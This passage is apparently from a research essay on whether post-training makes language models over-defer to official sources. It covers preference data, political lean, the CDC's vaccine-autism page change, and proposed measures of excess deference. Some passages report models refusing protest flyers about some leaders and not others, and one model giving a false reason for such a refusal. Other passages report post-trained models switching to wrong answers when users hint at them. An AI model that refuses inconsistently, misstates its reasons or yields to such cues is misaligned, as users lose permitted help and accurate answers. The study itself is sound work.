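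Preference training had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though on climate change the probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 and 27 points with two of the three methods they tried. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style. They then wrote 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. Training directly on these pairs clearly changed the model, but training through a reward model hardly did unless they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

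If the same holds for deference, ratings will affect it only where raters often choose between an answer that accepts the official account and one that challenges it. Such pairs are probably rare in public datasets, but companies may collect more of them, especially on elections and health.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the exact balance of opinions in the training data. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and trained three base models on mixes of answers ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. On questions covered in training, every method they tried exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the finished model typically sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The models also leaned the same way on new questions,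 but less strongly.

Training a model on balanced example answers removed its existing lean, but training it on balanced preference data left most of the lean in place. The lean also passed to other models trained on the first model's answers, even when those answers had nothing to do with opinions.

Developers often train a model on answers written by an older one, which makes the source of its deference harder to trace. A lean that first appears when the model is trained on these answers may come from the older model's pretraining text. Ratings can also influence a base model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that Alibaba used finished Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining text of Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. If raters had made Qwen2 deferential, Qwen2.5 could have learned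 some of that deference before anyone rated its answers.

### A left-leaning model may or may not trust officials

None of these political results measures deference to authority. Two models might lean equally far left, yet one might accept whatever government agencies publish about vaccines and air pollution while the other might doubt everything the police, the army and the intelligence services say. The scoring system that Ceron and colleagues used doesn't track support for the state either, because it counts support for a larger welfare state as left-wing and support for more policing as right-wing, though both expand the state's role.

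The 99% approval of Joe Biden is ambiguous for the same reason. Biden was president then, so the model may have favoured a Democrat, an officeholder, or both. Researchers could separate the two by inventing politicians and varying both their party and whether they are in power. A partisan model would favour the same party in either case, while a deferential one would favour whoever held office.

### The nearest measurements

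Bladon and Bent come closest to measuring favourability to governments at different stages. Besides Qwen's large shift towards China, they found that six of the seven model families moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country. All three Western developers' models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models became more so. Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). They compared only base and finished models, so they can't separate the effect of example answers from that of ratings. Taking a country's side in an imaginary dispute also differs from believing its government's figures.

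The nearest evidence on trust in sources comes from Gupta and colleagues, who added misleading cues to questions, such as a remark by the user that the answer is C. In four of five model families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as the post-trained model did. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, switching 5,580 times as a base model and about 3,680 times after post-training.

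If a "verified source" note works like these cues, post-training probably created most of the effect Kumar and Chopra found. But none of the cues was an official source, and following a source is partly separate from following a user. Base models may also do worse with prompts written for an assistant.

Researchers have tested other behaviours at every training stage of one model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) ran the same bias test on four released versions of OLMo 3 7B. The overall bias score was 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy through OLMo 3's training stages. No similar study of deference to official sources seems to exist.

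### An experiment on an open model

OLMo 3 would suit such a study because its developers have released the training data and the versions of the model after each stage. Researchers could give every version the paired tables from *Whose Facts Win?*, with one table credited to a ministry and the other to a newspaper, and measure the probability of each answer, so that the base model would not need to write a proper reply. A few worked examples, half of them favouring the ministry, would help the base model recognise the task. A second set of questions should cover disputes between an invented government and its critics, and researchers should count evasive answers separately.

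Post-training often makes a model more decisive about everything, which could look like growing deference. To allow for this, the researchers should also measure how much the model responds to a source's record, for instance by saying that one source has been right nine times in ten and the other six times in ten. They could then calculate:

relative weight of official status = effect of an official label / effect of a better record

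Both effects are changes in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given answer. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the model | Effect of official label | Effect of better record | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| After example answers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| After preference training | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In this case, the example answers doubled both effects, so the model became more decisive but did not give official status more relative weight. Preference training then doubled only the effect of the official label.

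This would show when deference appears but not why. To find the cause, the researchers could train four models that differ in two respects. In the last part of pretraining, which uses about a tenth of the computing power, two models would get the usual text and two would get text with the official documents replaced. Within each pair, one would get neutral preference data and the other data that favours official accounts. All four would learn from the same example answers.

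Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a given reward advantage shifts the log odds by the same amount wherever the model starts, so the effects of the training text and the ratings should add up. If official text alone adds 0.4 to the log odds and the ratings alone add 1.0, a model with both should reach 1.4, a probability of about 0.80 for the official answer. A result of 2.0, or 0.88, would mean that the two stages reinforce each other, which might happen if the reward model inherited a lean towards official answers from its base model.

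The answer for OLMo 3 might not hold for ChatGPT or Claude. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets often contain answers written by models and scored by an existing reward model, so one can learn little from these datasets about the choices of paid raters. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the first part of the experiment on their own models without any new training if they kept a copy of each model from each training stage.

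## When is trusting official sources simply accurate?

Training that makes a model rely more on official sources is harmful only if the model ends up relying on them more than their accuracy warrants. On many subjects, an official body is the best source, and a model that learned to discount it would give worse answers.

A national statistics office can question tens of thousands of households every month, which few newspapers or universities could afford to do. A court hears both sides, can compel witnesses to testify, and usually gives reasons that a higher court can check. A health agency collects reports of side effects from a whole country. For nearly 80 years, people around the world respected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for evidence-based leadership, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say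 CDC no longer trustworthy*. Such bodies also publish figures that embarrass the government, such as a rise in unemployment, and that is a good reason to believe them.

Second-guessing official sources usually makes a non-expert less accurate. Suppose an agency is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a reader is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the agency will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. The reader will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the agency, but only 80% of the time if she follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen at random.

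In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference. She argues that if someone has good grounds to think an authority is more likely than she is to get at the truth, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves the believer with no grounds for rejecting an authority's outrageous claim. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence among others.

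A defender of Zagzebski can reply that the believer keeps her reasons for trusting the authority, so she can withdraw that trust if she learns that the authority has become unreliable. But the earliest sign of this is often the authority's false claims. Lackey's view also seems to suit language models better. A model has been trained on many of the studies that an agency's advice rests on, so it would lose more relevant evidence than a lay reader would by setting its other evidence aside.

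### Interest, secrecy and copying

An official body can be reliable on average but often wrong on the questions that matter most. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 claims. It is right on 95% of the 900 routine ones and on half of the 100 that concern its own conduct. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but 50 of its 95 errors are about itself. A model that had learned only the overall record would put about 90% confidence in the ministry's claims about its own conduct, although only half of them are true.

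The remedy is to decide subject by subject whether to trust an official source. After the CDC changed its vaccine pages, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina advised the general public to stay off its website. But she said its flu and wastewater data were still sound, because states and the agency's scientists largely controlled those systems.

A claim can also be informative when its source has a stake in the matter. Iran's government had strong reasons to understate the number of people killed in January 2026, so its figure of 3,117 is believable as a minimum but is a poor estimate of the total.

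Secrecy makes a bad claim harder to catch. Iran cut off the internet, and governments can also withdraw what they once published, so that readers can't compare new claims with the old data. Hoffman (2026), in *Health Information Purges, Suppression, and Distortion*, argues that US federal agencies have removed thousands of health-related web pages and censored scientific publications.

Copying makes one source look like many. Suppose three sources each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. When a model trains on a million copies of one ministry's statement, most of them on sites with no official label, little in the text shows that they are copies. Accurate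 statistics get copied too, but the extra confidence does no harm when the statistics are right.

### Measuring excess deference

To find out whether a model trusts officials too much, researchers need cases where the official source was wrong, and an unofficial source of the same quality to compare it with:

excess deference = P(model follows official source | that source is wrong) − P(model follows unofficial source | that source is wrong)

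The two sources should be equally reliable on the kind of question asked. Here are four models with invented numbers, tested on 200 false claims from a ministry and 200 from a research institute with the same record:

| Model | Follows the wrong ministry | Follows the wrong institute | Excess deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | +25 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| D | 20% | 45% | −25 points |

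Model A defers to officials. With 200 claims of each kind, chance could move its score by nine or ten points either way, so this result would be fairly secure. Model B accepts claims from almost any source, which is a serious but different fault. Model D trusts officials less than their record justifies.

Model C might be good at spotting errors, or it might just avoid committing itself. The measure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers should also count how often each model follows the two sources when they are right. A model that is good at spotting errors would nearly always follow them in those cases, while one that avoids committing itself hardly ever would.

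Equal reliability is hard to ensure. If the ministry were right 95% of the time and the institute 80%, a sensible model would follow the ministry more often, and so would also follow more of its mistakes. Part of the gap would then be warranted trust. The trivia test by Kumar and Chopra doesn't yield a score because there is no reason to expect a "verified source" and a user who claims expertise to be equally reliable.

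*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses a test that researchers could adapt. The test presents a model with its earlier statement on a topic such as intermittent fasting, then with a conflicting claim. The source of that claim ranges from an anonymous online comment to a dietitian at a community clinic to the World Health Organization, and the quality of the evidence varies separately. Stating the same track record for every source would bring the test close to what the measure requires.

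*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does something similar for conflicts of interest. In one message, a bank analyst reports that a start-up keeps 82% of its customers, and another version adds that the same analyst had priced the start-up's funding round. A version for governments could give a ministry's account of a shooting, with and without a note that the ministry's own police fired the shots.

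Tests of false state claims, such as NPR's, provide half of the comparison needed. Nobody seems to have run the same test on false stories from private sources with an equally bad record, so it is unclear whether the state origin made models more or less likely to accept the claims.

Many health tests can't show whether a model is right to trust official sources, because they use official text as the answer key. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions from a government website, and their scores ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared the answers of 35 models with 142 recommendations from an official US panel. Both tests are useful where the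 official advice is sound, but a model that copied every official mistake would also get full marks.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Official positions on health usually match expert consensus, and when they do, no one can tell which of the two a model is following. On 19 November 2025, the CDC departed from that consensus on its web page about autism and vaccines. The page had stated that studies show no link between the two. In the new version, the CDC called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do.

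According to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said political appointees in the health department had made the change without input from the relevant staff. The department's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that the new page reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025) noted that the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk.

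The evidence is strongly against the new wording. A Danish study followed more than 650,000 children and found no significant difference in autism between those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and those who hadn't. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) noted that the revised page did not cite this study. ma.hu's *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak* (2026) describes a later American study of 2,560,035 children that also found no increased risk after MMR vaccination. No study can rule out every possible effect, so the CDC's new standard would cast doubt on the safety of almost anything.

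Deferring to officials wouldn't have given a clear answer, because officials disagreed. Massachusetts' public health commissioner called the CDC's new vaccine claims dangerous, and the state began removing links to federal health data from its own pages, according to WBUR's *Mass. officials rebuke ‘dangerous’ vaccine misinformation added to CDC website* (2025).

*Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,904 American adults. In the survey, 55% chose the American Academy of Pediatrics' statement that studies have found no credible link between vaccines and autism, only 18% chose the CDC's new wording, and 27% were unsure.

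No published study seems to compare chatbots' answers before and after the change, although the change is close to a natural experiment. Two informal tests from the following autumn gave conflicting results.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism, which goes against the CDC's new position. It also mentioned the CDC's advice to give two doses, at 12–15 months and at 4–6 years. A model would answer this way if it trusted the CDC on some subjects and not on others.

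That is encouraging, but ChatGPT might have learned its answer from the CDC's old page, which was up for years and which many other sites repeated. In that case, it was still deferring to the CDC, but to the agency's earlier position. The same doubt applies to the older models tested in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths, but all three came out before the CDC changed its page, when official and expert opinion agreed.

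The other test is of America.gov, a chatbot the White House launched in September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions. On vaccines and autism, the chatbot quoted both the old and the new CDC wording and took no side. This shows what happens when a developer restricts a chatbot to official sources, not what a model does by itself. It also shows that neutrality gives little protection against false government claims.

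Researchers could still run a better test by giving a model the CDC's new wording as a search result, once under the CDC's name and once under the name of an invented institute described as having the same record, and counting how often the model accepts it. They should also test the old wording, because a model that simply accepted whatever the CDC had published last would agree with both.

### When guidance changes back

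Official advice can also change faster than a model does. The CDC long recommended that babies receive a dose of hepatitis B vaccine within hours of birth. In late 2025, KFF Health News reported that advisers handpicked by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were preparing to discuss abandoning this advice. The agency then dropped it for most newborns. According to the health research group KFF, a federal judge later paused the recent changes to the childhood vaccine schedule, which temporarily restored the old recommendation. When Gounder tested America.gov, it was still following the page with the changes that the court had paused.

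Here the chatbot gave advice that was no longer official, so it failed even to defer to the official position. The court order settled which recommendation was in force but not which was better for babies, and a parent may well want to know both. A good answer would state the current recommendation, mention that it had changed twice, and explain what the evidence supports.

A model may give an outdated answer because it lacks information about a revision, rather than because of misplaced trust. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) helps to separate these causes by giving models an old clinical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. A model that gives the old advice only when it doesn't have the updated evidence lacks information, but if it still gives that advice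 when it has the evidence, more information won't be enough.

### Vaccine schedules in 59 countries

Useful information can also reach a model by the same route as state media. Waight and colleagues tested this with childhood vaccine schedules, which health ministries publish in fixed wording and in their own languages, much as China's government publishes its slogans. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age in months a child should receive a particular dose. The questions covered 1,128 doses in 59 countries and were in each country's main language. They counted an answer as a match only if it gave the exact month.

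The models mostly gave the American schedule. Claude Opus did so 64.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and GPT-4 77.8%. Many countries share the American timing, but where a country's timing differed, the models still gave the American one 51% to 69% of the time.

For the 487 doses with different timing, GPT-4o gave the local timing more often when the language was more concentrated in one country. It did so an estimated 8% of the time where the country has 60% of the language's speakers, and about 17% where it has 98%. We would expect this if ministries' text has more influence where few outsiders write in the language. Sometimes a model also named the country's health ministry as its source, though the question hadn't asked for one.

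More official influence would be an improvement in this case. A mother who asks in Korean when her baby needs a vaccine presumably wants the South Korean schedule, which the South Korean health authorities set. The American answer is unhelpful, though not strictly wrong, since the question didn't name a country. The low percentages suggest that the ministry's influence is too weak for most of these families. They also mean that a change in US policy could eventually alter what models tell parents in other countries, whose governments had no part in it.

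### Which of the behaviours are errors?

Some of the behaviours that researchers have measured are mistakes regardless of which source is right. In *Whose Facts Win?*, for example, models were swayed by a repeated table and picked a date even when the tables couldn't settle it, but neither mistake is deference to official sources.

An answer can also be too confident when nobody knows the truth. Giving 3,117 as the Iranian death toll without mentioning a higher count from a group with a better record is already an error, whatever the final figure turns out to be. Mistral's unqualified statement that Russia had taken Volnoye would likewise have been too confident even if Russia's defence ministry had been telling the truth.

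A model that drops a correct trivia answer because of a "verified source" note always ends up with a wrong answer. The switch may still have been reasonable if the first answer was a guess. Whether the model deferred too much depends on how it would have treated an unofficial source with the same track record.

No one can judge whether a model is right to prefer an invented civil registry to an invented newspaper, because neither has a record of accuracy. A real registry probably deserves that preference, but a real interior ministry probably doesn't when the question is about its own police.

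Cases where a model describes China more favourably in Chinese than in English are harder to classify. If the model says in one language that China is an autocracy and denies it in the other, at least one answer is wrong, unless the word means something different in each language. But most of these comparisons recorded only which answer was more favourable, and two answers can differ in tone while both are accurate. Researchers would have to check the individual claims to find the errors.

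A refusal to write a protest flyer should be judged by whether the model treats similar leaders alike, not by accuracy, because a refusal makes no claim about the world. Several models plainly fail this test. The explanation a model gives for refusing can be true or false, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a false one when it justified refusing a flyer about Erdoğan with a rule that it didn't apply to Trump.
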